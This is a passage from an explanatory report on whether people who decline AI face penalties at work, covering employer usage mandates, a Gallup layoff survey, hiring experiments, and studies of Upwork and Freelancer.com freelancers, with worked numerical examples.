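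Meta adopted a similar policy and then largely abandoned it. In 2025 it told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation from 2026. WIRED reported in September 2026 that, in practice, Meta assessed how far people used chatbots and agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) to improve their daily work. One employee built a leaderboard that ranked roughly 85,000 colleagues by how many tokens (the fragments of text that AI models process) they used. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to Fortune (2026).

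That comes to about 700 million tokens per employee, or hundreds of millions of words, far more than anyone could read in a month. Much of it probably came from AI agents working through code and documents on their own. But some Meta employees told WIRED that colleagues had prompted the tools repeatedly or frivolously to raise their totals. The employee who built the leaderboard took it down in April 2026.

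Amazon also had a leaderboard, called KiroRank, and aimed to have more than 80% of developers using AI every week. It told employees that their totals would not count in reviews, but several told the *Financial Times* that they worried managers were watching, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. An employer can evidently pressure people without a formal penalty. Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May and switched to measuring AI-assisted code that ships, according to the *Miami Herald*.

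Counting AI use can also put employees at a disadvantage even if they never declined to use it. Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May 2026, and about two dozen employees sued in July. Those who had been on health or family leave argue that they could not build up AI usage while away and that Meta unfairly penalised them for it. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the judge let the layoffs go ahead but saw "serious questions" in the case. Meta denies the allegations and says it never used labels such as "AI Native" to evaluate anyone.

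In September Meta removed AI use from its review criteria, and its new guidance accepts results achieved with "AI or other means". A spokesperson told WIRED that Meta had always judged people on their contributions. Some employees were relieved that they no longer had to use AI where it made no sense. Cost may have influenced the change as much as fairness did. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* cites a June report that Google was limiting Meta's supply of tokens. Meta had also called off another round of layoffs as software bugs linked to its reliance on AI increased.

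Some employers are still looking for a better measure than usage or time saved. At the cybersecurity company Mimecast, managers consider AI in reviews but give no credit for either. In *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, Stoller (2026) quotes Tim Seamans, Mimecast's vice president of AI acceleration, as saying that what counts is "the value they create". Bonuses depend partly on company targets that do not formally require AI.

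A Mimecast employee who meets every expectation without AI should do well under such a system, but Seamans calls the targets "almost unachievable" without reshaping the work around AI. He expects people who resist the "AI-native mindset" to drift towards an under-delivering rating. Managers also receive regular reports on each person's AI use, which may well affect how they judge that person's results.

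All these accounts describe rules and reactions to them, and none compares how much users and non-users produced. They confirm that people can lose a promotion or a job for declining AI. The employers are mostly large technology and consulting firms, so the risk is probably much lower in a school office or a bakery. An employee can also avoid one company's rule by moving to another, though the move may have drawbacks.

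### Three times the layoff risk?

A 2026 Gallup survey seems to show a penalty across the tech industry for workers who rarely use AI. Gallup surveyed more than 23,000 workers in February, including 660 who were unemployed after their employers eliminated their jobs. It estimated that American tech workers who used AI less than monthly had an 18% chance of being laid off, compared with 6% for those who used it at least monthly. News outlets presented this as a warning, with headlines such as The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*.

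Gallup's article *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, by James and Pendell, explains that Gallup identified these people by asking adults who were out of work whether a layoff was the reason. Anyone who had lost a job and found another before February therefore counted as employed. The 18% and 6% depend on how quickly people found new work as well as on whom employers dismissed.

An extreme, invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a tech industry has 1,000 regular AI users and 1,000 other workers, and employers lay off 200 from each group. By the time of the survey, 140 of the laid-off users have new jobs, but only 20 of the others do. Gallup would find 60 users and 180 non-users out of work, or 6% and 18%, even though both groups had faced the same risk of a layoff. The real difference in rehiring is unlikely to be that large, but if recruiters prefer applicants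 with AI skills, it could explain part of the gap. Non-users would still be worse off, but because they had more trouble finding new jobs, rather than because they were more likely to be laid off, as the headlines suggest.

The laid-off and employed workers also described different periods. Four in five of the laid-off workers had lost their jobs within the past year, and about one in ten more than two years earlier. Someone who left a tech company in spring 2025 presumably reported how she used AI there, when fewer people used it, while someone still employed reported on early 2026. James and Pendell write that the link between AI use and layoffs across the workforce holds after adjusting for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. But people who are still employed have no layoff date, so that adjustment probably doesn't remove the problem completely.

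Only 13% of the laid-off workers had been in tech, or about 86 people if the percentage applies to the 660. If half of them were regular AI users, a true ratio of two, or of four and a half, could easily have come out as the reported three by chance. Chance probably can't explain the whole gap, but "three times" is only a rough estimate.

People's jobs and employers may affect whether they are laid off more than their attitude to AI does. A tech company that cuts its event organisers or office managers lays off people who may have had little use for AI, however willing they were to try it. A struggling company might put off buying AI tools and then cut jobs, so the people it laid off would appear in the survey as non-users. Or managers may have kept the people they rated most highly, who happened to be the keenest on new tools. Mandates could also play a part, if some employers used AI scores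 to decide whom to let go.

James and Pendell acknowledge several of these possibilities, including skills, type of role and other unmeasured factors. Gallup's chief workplace scientist, Jim Harter, told Bloomberg that AI's influence on job cuts was still an open question, NDTV reports. Only 1% of the laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main cause. James and Pendell still conclude that regular users "appear more insulated from layoffs", and they end their article by inviting employers to measure AI adoption among their staff, a service Gallup provides.

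The pattern was weaker across all industries than in tech. Overall, 62% of laid-off workers used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of people in work. This 12-point difference is worth following up, ideally by recording people's AI use first and then tracking who loses a job.

### Two CVs, side by side

Recruiters' preferences are easier to test, because researchers can invent the applicants. For *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), Stephany, Teutloff and Leone used an online platform in August and September 2025 to recruit 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States. Each participant saw 10 to 15 pairs of made-up CVs and chose one candidate from each pair to invite to an interview. The jobs were software engineer, office assistant and graphic designer.

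In the simplest comparisons, the two candidates had similar ages and qualifications, but one also had a randomly assigned type of AI skill. Some of the candidates with AI skills only listed them, such as AI-powered scheduling or generating images. Others had a certificate from a university, a technology company or LinkedIn. If recruiters didn't care about AI, they would have picked each candidate half the time.

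| Job | Chance that recruiters picked the candidate with AI skills | Recruiters negative about AI skills | Recruiters positive about AI skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 60% to 71% | 22.0% | 72.9% |
| Office assistant | 55% to 60% | 24.8% | 70.1% |
| Graphic designer | About 50% to 62% | 43.8% | 49.0% |

The ranges cover the different ways of showing AI skills. Overall, Stephany and colleagues put the advantage at 8 to 15 percentage points. Graphic designers gained least, and those who listed AI skills without a certificate gained almost nothing. Many recruiters for design jobs disliked the idea of AI in creative work. They may have suspected that a designer who relies on an image generator has less talent.

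Across the three jobs, candidates with AI skills and a company certificate won 62% of the time against candidates who left AI off their CVs. That is 12 points above an even chance, but the gap between the two groups was 24 points, because those who left AI off won only 38% of the time.

But the experiment forces a choice that real recruiters may not face. If two CVs are nearly identical, even a slight preference for AI skills can decide the choice, whereas an employer with two good applicants can interview both. The candidate without AI skills in these pairs also had no other extra skill, and a certificate in bookkeeping or a second language might have helped just as much. Stephany and colleagues did give some candidates a rival certificate, such as one in project management, but only in pairs where the person with AI skills was older or less educated.

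In those pairs, candidates of about 60 without AI skills won only 30% to 38% of the time against rivals of about 32. With AI certificates, older software engineers and office assistants had a nearly even chance. Among office assistants with less education, a university certificate in AI raised the chance of an interview by up to 25 percentage points. A short course could therefore offset much of the prejudice some applicants face, at least in theory.

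Recruiters who often used AI themselves had a much stronger preference for candidates with AI skills. Those who used it daily or weekly picked software engineers with AI skills almost 75% of the time. Among recruiters who used it monthly or less, candidates with AI skills mostly had a 50% to 55% chance of being picked. An applicant's prospects may therefore depend on who reads her CV. Stephany and colleagues expect the penalty for lacking AI skills to grow as more hiring managers use AI.

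Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the work. Microsoft sells AI tools and owns LinkedIn, whose certificates were among those tested, so it benefits if people believe that AI skills get them hired. Not all the results favor the company. LinkedIn certificates did best for software engineers with no disadvantage, but for older candidates they did worse than simply listing the skills.

The experiment's CVs differed in the AI skills candidates claimed, and no one checked whether the candidates had them. Someone who once took a free course and hasn't opened a chatbot since could list the same certificate as a daily user. The experiment therefore measures a penalty for not mentioning AI, which is easier to avoid than a penalty for not using it. If everyone starts listing AI skills, the advantage of doing so will disappear, although leaving them off could still look odd.

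Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) got a different result when they tested real employers. For *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, they sent CVs in response to 1,185 job adverts in Britain. Some CVs listed AI qualifications, but these had no overall effect on employers' responses. Stephany and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the value of AI skills depends heavily on context.

The two results may differ because people favour AI skills more readily in an online survey than when filling a real vacancy, or because the real adverts were for different kinds of job. Stephany and colleagues accept that their results rest on hypothetical choices. Sending a new batch of CVs to employers with real vacancies would show how much of the 8-to-15-point advantage remains.

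### Colleagues who think less of AI users

Using AI can also damage a person's reputation at work. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. In one, participants read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the employees who had used AI as lazier, less competent and less independent than the others.

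People seem to expect this. In another of the experiments, participants imagined using either an AI tool or ordinary software for their work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to consider them lazier and easier to replace, and they were less willing to tell their managers and colleagues about it. An office could then contain many AI users who each think they should keep quiet about it, and a colleague who declines AI might underestimate how many of the people around her use it.

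The judgement depended on who made it, as it did with the recruiters. In a hiring task, managers who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to choose a candidate who used it regularly, while managers who used it often preferred such candidates. The disapproval also weakened when AI was clearly useful for the job. As with the invented CVs, participants were judging people they would never meet. They might be more forgiving of a colleague whose work they already knew and liked, or less forgiving if they had to correct her chatbot's mistakes.

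These reactions make rules like Shopify's harder to satisfy. Shopify requires its staff to use AI, and peer reviews take that use into account. An employee who hides her chatbot use from sceptical teammates risks a poor review for not using AI, but if she is open about it, the same teammates may think she is lazy. An employee whose manager never uses AI may even benefit from declining it.

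## Upwork: pay and demand for freelancers since ChatGPT

Freelancers rarely have a boss who can order them to use AI, but their clients can hire someone cheaper or try the job with a chatbot first. Upwork, one of the largest online marketplaces for freelance work, says that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. Researchers who studied such marketplaces found that demand fell in the kinds of work chatbots do well, even for freelancers with excellent records. Their studies are good evidence of a market-wide loss, but because they didn't record which freelancers used AI, they provide almost no evidence on whether those who don't use it lost more.

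### What the 34% compares

Upwork (2026) published the figure in a July press release about a report that combines a survey of 2,400 skilled American workers with records from Upwork's marketplace. The release compares freelancers "performing AI work" with "those not incorporating AI". Allwork.Space's *Skilled freelancing jumps 36 as AI rewards expertise over routine work* (2026) instead described this as a gap between freelancers who use AI and those who do not.

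Upwork used a language model to identify and classify AI-related jobs, so the 34% is a gap between kinds of job. An earlier Upwork article, *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace*, is clearer about this. It gives a premium of more than 40% over "non-AI-related work" and mentions about 80,000 specialists on the site who design, build and train AI systems. A programmer who builds a chatbot for a bank presumably counts as doing AI work, but a copywriter who quietly drafts ordinary blog posts with ChatGPT may well not, because nothing in the job mentions AI.

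Suppose writers charge $30 an hour and programmers $60, whether or not a job involves AI. If programmers do 60% of the AI work and 20% of the other work, AI work pays $48 an hour on average and other work $36. That gap of a third is almost the same as Upwork's 34%, even though AI has not raised anyone's rate. Using AI may still raise pay enough to explain some of Upwork's gap, but Upwork would have to compare similar freelancers doing the same kind of job to find out.

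Ruul's *Final Freelance Economy Report 2026* (2026) still uses the figure to warn freelancers to "integrate AI or fall behind", and calls the premium for AI-enabled freelancers "real and widening". Upwork's two figures for this premium fell from over 40% to 34%, though Upwork may have defined AI work differently each time.

Upwork's release also shows that AI work can become less lucrative. In generative AI and creative production, freelancers started 90% more contracts than a year earlier but earned 13% less per contract. Total earnings in the category therefore rose by roughly 65% (1.90 × 0.87 = 1.65). Upwork doesn't say how many freelancers shared that total. If their number stayed the same, average earnings also rose by roughly 65%, but if it grew by 90%, the average fell by 13%. The drop in earnings per contract may reflect smaller jobs rather than lower prices for the same job.

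More specialised work did better. Earnings rose 45% for freelancers doing more complex work with AI. In established professions where experts had added AI to their services, volume grew 72% and earnings 22%. Upwork concludes that judgment matters more than just using AI. That is plausible, but people with scarce expertise often earned more before AI too.

*Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, also finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. It too compares projects with one another, and both companies benefit if freelancers and clients take up AI.

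### Fewer jobs, even for the top-rated

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) follows about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It uses difference-in-differences to compare people in writing, editing and proofreading with people in less affected occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, the writers and editors got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than the trend in the other occupations would predict, and the gap was still growing when the data ended.

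Most freelancers in the study already earned little on Upwork, about $181 a month on average, so a 5.2% change is around $9. The earnings estimate is less certain than the one for jobs. Without adjustments for each freelancer's past work and ratings, it shrinks to 3.5%, and its margin of error includes zero.

However, freelancers in design, art and image editing also had fewer jobs (down 2.1%) and lower earnings (down 5.2%) after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. A similar drop in a different group at a different time makes a seasonal dip or a problem specific to writing a less likely explanation.

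A good record didn't protect writers. About a third of the freelancers had Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. Among writers and editors without it, jobs fell by 1.7% and income by 5.4%. For those with the badge, jobs fell by a further 2.4% and income by a further 8.7%. Among designers, the badge made no clear difference, but those with higher past earnings lost more. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, by the same researchers, states outright that the best freelancers suffered most. Their paper calls the evidence suggestive, which seems fairer, since several of the differences could be due to chance.

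Top freelancers usually charge more, and Hui and colleagues found that these freelancers did not cut their prices much after AI arrived. Clients may therefore have switched to something cheaper. Alternatively, less skilled freelancers may have started using AI sooner and caught up. In that case AI users would have gained on non-users, but the researchers couldn't see who used AI.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted job posts on a large freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing, coding and other work that is easy to automate had fallen 21% relative to posts for work that depends on manual skills. The Decoder reports that the study covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, and that the fall was 30% for writing and 21% for software and web development.

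These falls in job posts look much larger than the 2% fall in jobs per freelancer that Hui and colleagues found, but the two measures differ. Most freelancers in Hui and colleagues' study got no new job in a typical month, so their count could not fall. Also, not every post leads to a hire.

Fewer posts also mean more competition for each one, as Demirci and colleagues found. If 100 posts attract 15 applicants each and the number of posts falls to 79, the same 1,500 applications come to about 19 per post. Better applications could help one freelancer get a larger share of the work, but they wouldn't increase the number of posts.

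*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted freelance job posts into 116 kinds of skill. Demand for skills that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below its expected trend, most steeply for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand rose for some skills that ChatGPT complemented or didn't affect.

A marketplace can therefore do well while its translators do badly. Upwork has described substitution by AI as "limited and transitional". *In-Demand Skills 2026* (Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu, 2026), also published by Upwork, reports that the need for in-demand skills remains stable. That is useful to people who have those skills, but it provides little information about the skills that clients no longer want.

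### Do clients still pay for a good record?

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed Upwork freelancers for much longer. They studied 49,610 people who had at least one contract in 2022, and the 2.26 million contracts those people won between January 2021 and March 2026. They scored each line of work for exposure by counting tasks on which a language model could cut the time by at least half without loss of quality. Translation scored 0.80, accounting 0.20 and photography 0.02.

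They then tried to find out what clients were looking for. For each quarter, they built a statistical model that predicted how much work a freelancer would get from four kinds of information in her profile:

- self-presentation, such as her title, description and listed skills
- credentials, meaning her education, past employment and portfolio
- reputation, meaning her earlier contracts, ratings, feedback and badges
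- price, meaning her posted hourly rate

To see how much each kind contributed, they used a method from game theory called the Shapley value. It adds the kinds of information in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. The contributions always add up to the whole:

predicted demand = average demand + self-presentation + credentials + reputation + price

A made-up example with only two kinds of information, reputation and price, shows the calculation. The average freelancer wins 2 contracts a quarter. For one translator, the model predicts 3 contracts from her reputation alone, 2.4 from her price alone, and 3.2 from both. Reputation adds 1 contract when it comes first and 0.8 when it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.9. Price adds 0.4 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, so its contribution is 0.3. Together they account for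 the 1.2 contracts by which her prediction exceeds the average.

The table gives the changes after ChatGPT in the most exposed work, relative to work with no exposure.

| | Whole period after ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of self-presentation, credentials and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

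Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as commoditisation. Clients expect AI to make one freelancer's work much like another's, so they give less weight to skill and more to price.

The 7.8% doesn't mean that clients cared 7.8% less about skill, though. The contributions have to add up to total demand, which fell by 7.0%, so at least one of them had to fall, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. A profile also shows what kind of work a freelancer does. If clients hired half as many translators, regardless of skill, the model would predict less work for anyone whose profile mentions translation. The contribution of self-presentation would then fall even if clients were just as selective as before. The contribution of price rose only slightly, but this is more informative because total demand fell.

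Siddiq and Zhang also tested their explanation more directly. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with stronger profiles won more work than those with weaker ones. In the most exposed work, this lead then shrank by 6.2% relative to unexposed work, and by 10.3% in the last four quarters. Demand also shifted from the more expensive half of freelancers to the cheaper half, by 7.9% in the last four quarters. The shift over the whole period was 3.2%, which could be due to chance.

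Even the later results are less certain than they appear, because they depend on differences between only 102 kinds of work. When Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores at random 2,000 times, about 17% of the shuffles produced a change for strong profiles at least as large as the one they had found, and 12% produced a price change at least as large. Only 0.5% of shuffles produced both, so commoditisation remains a reasonable explanation.

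Siddiq and Zhang collected the profiles in March 2026, so the data exclude freelancers who had already closed their accounts, who may have lost the most work. The posted prices also date from that month, so a freelancer who had recently halved her rate would count as cheap for the whole period. However, past hourly contracts suggest that most people's rates changed little.

The exposure scores also look dated. Graphic design scores zero and back-end programming 0.05, though designers had already lost work to image generators by 2023 and AI has since become very good at coding. Treating designers and programmers as unaffected probably makes the estimated losses too small.

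These studies cannot show whether a translator would have lost less work by using AI. Data from the rival site Freelancer.com, where only some bidders had an AI tool for writing cover letters, come closer to showing this.

### The adoption bind

If clients increasingly choose on price, freelancers have a reason to use AI to work faster and charge less. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, proposed the term "adoption bind" for what may follow. He interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups.

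Of the 16 who expected AI to replace people, 11 thought it would affect beginners, those doing basic tasks or those in other fields, rather than themselves. One digital marketer said AI would replace "those who cannot do anything", while fairly good freelancers could use it to become more productive.

Some also described falling prices. Sajjad Hossain, who used to design logos, said the freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule not to charge less than $5 for one, but people later charged $1 to $3. He mainly blamed inexperienced freelancers for undercutting others, and then AI and template sites such as Canva. Israt Jahan, who does marketing and design, said clients offered her less on the grounds that "I can do this with AI, too". A client can make that argument without using AI, so it could lower prices even for a designer who refuses to use AI.

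An invented example shows how the bind could work. Rina and Tom are the only logo designers in a small market, where clients buy 20 logos a week. A logo takes four hours by hand or two with AI. Designers who work by hand charge $50, and those who use AI charge $40 to attract more orders. If only one of them uses AI, that person gets 15 of the 20 orders. Their weekly earnings are:

| | Tom declines AI | Tom uses AI |
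|---|---|---|
| Rina declines AI | Rina $500, Tom $500 | Rina $250, Tom $600 |
| Rina uses AI | Rina $600, Tom $250 | Rina $400, Tom $400 |

Rina earns more with AI whether or not Tom uses it. She gets $600 instead of $500 if he doesn't, and $400 instead of $250 if he does. Tom faces the same choice, so both adopt AI and each ends up with $400, $100 less than before. If Rina then gave up AI on her own, she would lose another $150. The $150 is a non-user penalty and the $100 is a market-wide loss. The warning to adopt AI is therefore correct in this market, even though AI has made both designers poorer.

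They could agree to keep charging $50, but each could then earn more by breaking the agreement, much as Hossain's acquaintances broke their $5 rule.

The loss would not show up in hourly pay. Each designer earned $500 for 40 hours of work by hand, or $12.50 an hour. With AI, each earns $400 for 20 hours, or $20 an hour. Their weekly income is down 20% even though their hourly pay is up 60%. They could make up the difference by filling the spare 20 hours with other work, if they can find enough of it.

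The bind also disappears if lower prices attract enough new customers. At $40 a logo, Rina and Tom need 25 orders a week between them to earn as much as before, and with 30 they would each make $600. This may have happened in Upwork's creative category, where the number of contracts grew much faster than earnings per contract fell. But some of those contracts may have replaced ordinary design jobs that Upwork counts in other categories.

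Hasan presents the bind as a proposition to test. Only three of his participants described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Most participants were students he found through personal networks and Facebook groups, and he heard about clients only from freelancers. He suggests tracking what clients offer for the same kind of task over time, which would show whether prices change with the time a task takes, and how many jobs go to new accounts, which would show whether beginners can still get started.

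### Paid to fix the machine's draft

Some clients now produce a first draft with AI and hire a freelancer to fix it. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) reports, based on ongoing interviews, that clients pay less for this than they used to pay for original work. Writers who don't use AI themselves can therefore still end up earning their living by correcting its output.

Translators faced this arrangement earlier, when agencies began sending them machine translations to correct. Agencies pay less for correcting a translation than for writing a new one, though catching a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning can take more care than translating it from scratch. Rajpal also cites research that found people pay less for AI-assisted work even when its quality is the same.

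Rajpal worries that freelancers who correct AI output will lose their own skills. Freelancers learn mostly through paid work, so a writer who spends her days removing a chatbot's mistakes gets less practice at writing. If AI then improves enough to need no correction, she loses that work too, and her writing skills have already faded. Rajpal calls this a compounding trap, but nobody has yet tested whether these freelancers write or program worse than before.

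Some repair work requires skill and experience. One of Hasan's participants, a web developer, said that clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI and then get stuck. Finishing it takes a fairly senior developer, who may be able to charge senior rates. Beginners are at greater risk because they used to learn on the parts that clients now generate themselves.

### What if clients need no freelancer?

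The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI system can complete a freelance project on its own. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 real projects took professionals over 6,000 hours in total and were worth more than $140,000 combined. They include architecture, video, data analysis and graphic design, which Siddiq and Zhang's scores treat as having no exposure. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

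When the index came out in October 2025, the best score was 2.5% (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*). By July 2026 it had reached 15.8% (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*), equivalent to about 99 of the 240 projects, up from six a year earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

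Such scores affect whether clients hire anyone. The projects were worth about $580 each on average, and in July the Center for AI Safety capped the best model's costs at $150 per project. Suppose a client lets AI try a $580 project for $150 and hires a freelancer if it fails. With a 15.8% chance of success, the client would spend about $638 on average, so hiring the freelancer straight away would be cheaper. With a 41.3% chance, the average falls to about $490. Trying AI first saves money once the success rate passes about 26%, as the best model's did between July and November.

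A freelancer can't prevent this loss by using AI, because the client no longer needs her for the job. In Rina and Tom's market, if clients made five of the 20 logos themselves, the two designers would each earn $300 instead of $400, even if both used AI. A freelancer who uses AI might win some of these clients back by offering to run the tools and check the results, if the time and trouble she saves them is worth more than her fee.

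AI work can be hard to check. In July, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and malformed. A client would have had to open the model to notice. Clients who can't tell good work from bad may prefer to pay someone who can.

The index also consists of self-contained projects with a written brief and all the necessary files. Ongoing work for one client may require knowledge that nobody has written down. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees. Moving from small jobs to larger ones may not protect freelancers, though. In the July results, AI was no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken professionals longer.

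## Freelancer.com: a letter-writing tool that only some bidders had

In April 2023 the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com gave an AI tool for writing cover letters only to people on its more expensive plans. Employers may have replied more often to freelancers who used it. If so, non-users lost out directly to users. But employers also began to give less weight to well-tailored letters, including those written without the tool.

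### Who had the tool and what employers saw

Employers on Freelancer.com post job descriptions, and freelancers bid with a price and a short cover letter. The site ranks the bids mainly by the bidders' past work and reviews. Employers often chat privately with a few bidders before choosing one, and researchers call such a chat a callback.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) covers 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. Freelancer.com launched the tool on 19 April without announcing it beforehand. With one click, a bidder got a letter based on the job description and her profile. She could edit the letter or send it as it was.

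Only members on the Plus plan ($8.95 a month) or higher could use the tool. Plus members could also send 100 bids a month, compared with six on the free plan, and sales of these plans didn't change noticeably when the tool arrived. Employers couldn't see which plan a bidder had or whether a letter came from the tool, so unlike recruiters reading about AI skills on a CV, they had no sure way to reward or punish its use.

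Bidders chose their own plans, so those with access to the tool may have differed from the rest in other ways. They sent about 19 bids per active week, compared with about two for bidders without access. Cui and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare how results changed for 3,853 bidders with access and 14,395 without it.

The tool's effect is hard to separate from that of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March and which could also write letters for anyone who paid $20 a month. Bidders on the higher plans may have been more willing to pay for it. Cui and colleagues assumed that GPT-4's effect on each group had settled within a month, and measured the tool's effect from there. This adjustment reduces the estimated effect of access on callbacks from 0.78 to 0.38 percentage points. If GPT-4's effect was still growing in late April, some of the remaining effect may also be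 due to GPT-4.

### Better letters and perhaps more callbacks

The tool made letters more tailored to the job. Cui and colleagues scored tailoring from 0 to 1 by how closely a letter's keywords matched those in the job description. Using the tool raised a letter's score by about 0.18, from an average of 0.11. For a job to add a scrolling section to a website, a letter from the tool scored 0.541. A polished but generic letter scored 0.001, while one that ended "Plz chat now bro!" scored 0.339 because it mentioned the task.

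The effect on callbacks is much less certain. Before the launch, 7.37% of bids from people who later got access led to a callback, and access raised this by 0.38 percentage points. Most of their letters were written without the tool, so using it should have a larger effect than having access to it. Cui and colleagues estimate that using the tool raised the chance of a callback by 3.22 percentage points, which would mean an increase from about seven callbacks per 100 letters to between 10 and 11.

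The larger figure is the effect of access divided by the extra use that access caused, about 12 letters in every 100 (0.38 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 3.2). This calculation is valid only if access made no difference to the other 88 letters. Within its margin of error, the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 6.3 points.

Cui and colleagues also checked whether their findings would hold if the two groups' results had not been moving in parallel. The finding on tailoring held under fairly large departures from that assumption, but the finding on callbacks did not. The callback estimates were positive in the first two months, but in most months the margin of error included zero. The researchers therefore call the callback result suggestive.

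A callback is also only a conversation. Before the launch, about six bids in 1,000 led to a job offer, and the comparison of people with and without access doesn't cover offers. The two groups' asking prices showed no sign of diverging. The study therefore can't show that anyone earned more by using the tool.

### When good letters become common

An invented example shows how a letter-writing tool can move work between bidders without creating any. Suppose 100 freelancers compete for ten jobs. Twenty write tailored letters themselves, and 80 send generic ones. Employers are six times as likely to hire someone with a tailored letter as someone with a generic one. Then 40 of the 80 start using an AI tool that makes their letters look like the tailored ones.

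| Freelancers | Jobs before the tool | Jobs if employers still trust letters | Jobs if employers ignore letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 who tailor their own letters | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 40 who start using the tool | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 40 who keep sending generic letters | 2 | 1 | 4 |

While employers still trust the letters, both groups of non-users lose half their work to the tool's users. If employers then ignore letters and choose at random, the 40 people with generic letters end up with more work than they had at the start, while the careful writers lose even more. Switching to the tool would save the careful writers time, but they wouldn't recover the lost work, because their letters already looked as good as the tool's.

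Freelancer.com seems to have ended up between the last two columns. In the months after the launch, the tool wrote 16.8% of all letters. It most improved the letters of people who had tailored theirs least, so employers could tell less from a letter about who had made an effort. Before the launch, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored was associated with about 0.49 extra callbacks per 100 bids, but afterwards this fell by 52%, to about 0.24. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

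Employers adjusted within the first month. The link with callbacks fell by 51% among those who had hired on the site in the previous three months and by 28.5% among the rest. Few employers hire often enough to learn from a series of disappointing freelancers, so Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers noticed how much the letters had changed.

Employers also paid more attention to bidders' records. The link between a bidder's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger, though the link between the score and job offers didn't change. Employers' response to price barely changed, whereas Siddiq and Zhang found that price had become slightly more important on Upwork.

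Across the market, employers chatted with bidders, hired someone and saw the work completed on about the same share of jobs as before. Neither the average bid nor the average winning bid changed noticeably. Any extra work that the tool's users won would therefore probably have gone to other bidders otherwise.

### Did bidders without the tool lose?

An earlier version of the paper included a mathematical model in which bidders without access do lose. Employers in the model know that some bidders have the tool, but not which ones. They read each letter with some suspicion, and, leaving out an adjustment for luck, their reasoning is:

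estimated quality = letter's score − (boost from the tool × chance that the bidder had it)

Suppose the tool adds 20 points to a letter scored out of 100. An employer reads a letter that scores 80 and thinks there is a 75% chance that the bidder had the tool. She subtracts 15 points (75% of 20) and treats the letter as a 65. Because she can't tell who had the tool, a bidder who would have scored 60 without it gains five points, while a bidder who wrote the 80-point letter herself loses 15.

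Someone without the tool who sends a poor letter loses much less. If a letter scores 30, the employer may see only a 10% chance that AI helped and subtract two points. But the model treats each bidder separately, so it leaves out the work that people lose when rivals with the tool move ahead of them.

The data support part of this. Among letters written without the site's tool, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36%, so employers seem to have become suspicious of everyone's letters. It weakened by 70% among letters written with the tool, which suggests that employers could recognise some of them. But some of the letters written without the site's tool may have come from ChatGPT.

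The study doesn't directly test whether bidders without access got fewer callbacks than they would have in a market without the tool. The 0.38-point gap between the two groups could have arisen because users gained callbacks or because the others lost them. The tool launched across the whole site on one day, so there was no unaffected part of the market to compare against.

Some of the gap may also have come from employers' new interest in reputation. Bidders with access had better reputation scores to begin with, averaging 0.77 compared with 0.59, so they would have benefited from this shift even if they had never opened the tool. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that it could account for about 0.2 of the 0.38 points. (The reverse is also possible. Reputation may only seem to matter more because people with good reputations were likelier to have the tool.)

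Most bidders could have avoided any penalty by paying $8.95 a month or by using a chatbot elsewhere. By late 2026 a free chatbot can write a tailored letter in seconds, so having one probably gives a bidder little advantage.

### A few minutes of editing

Most people who used the tool barely edited its drafts. They submitted more than three quarters of the drafts within a minute of clicking the button, and only about 5% after five minutes or more. Bidders who had written more tailored letters before the launch tended to spend longer on the AI's drafts.

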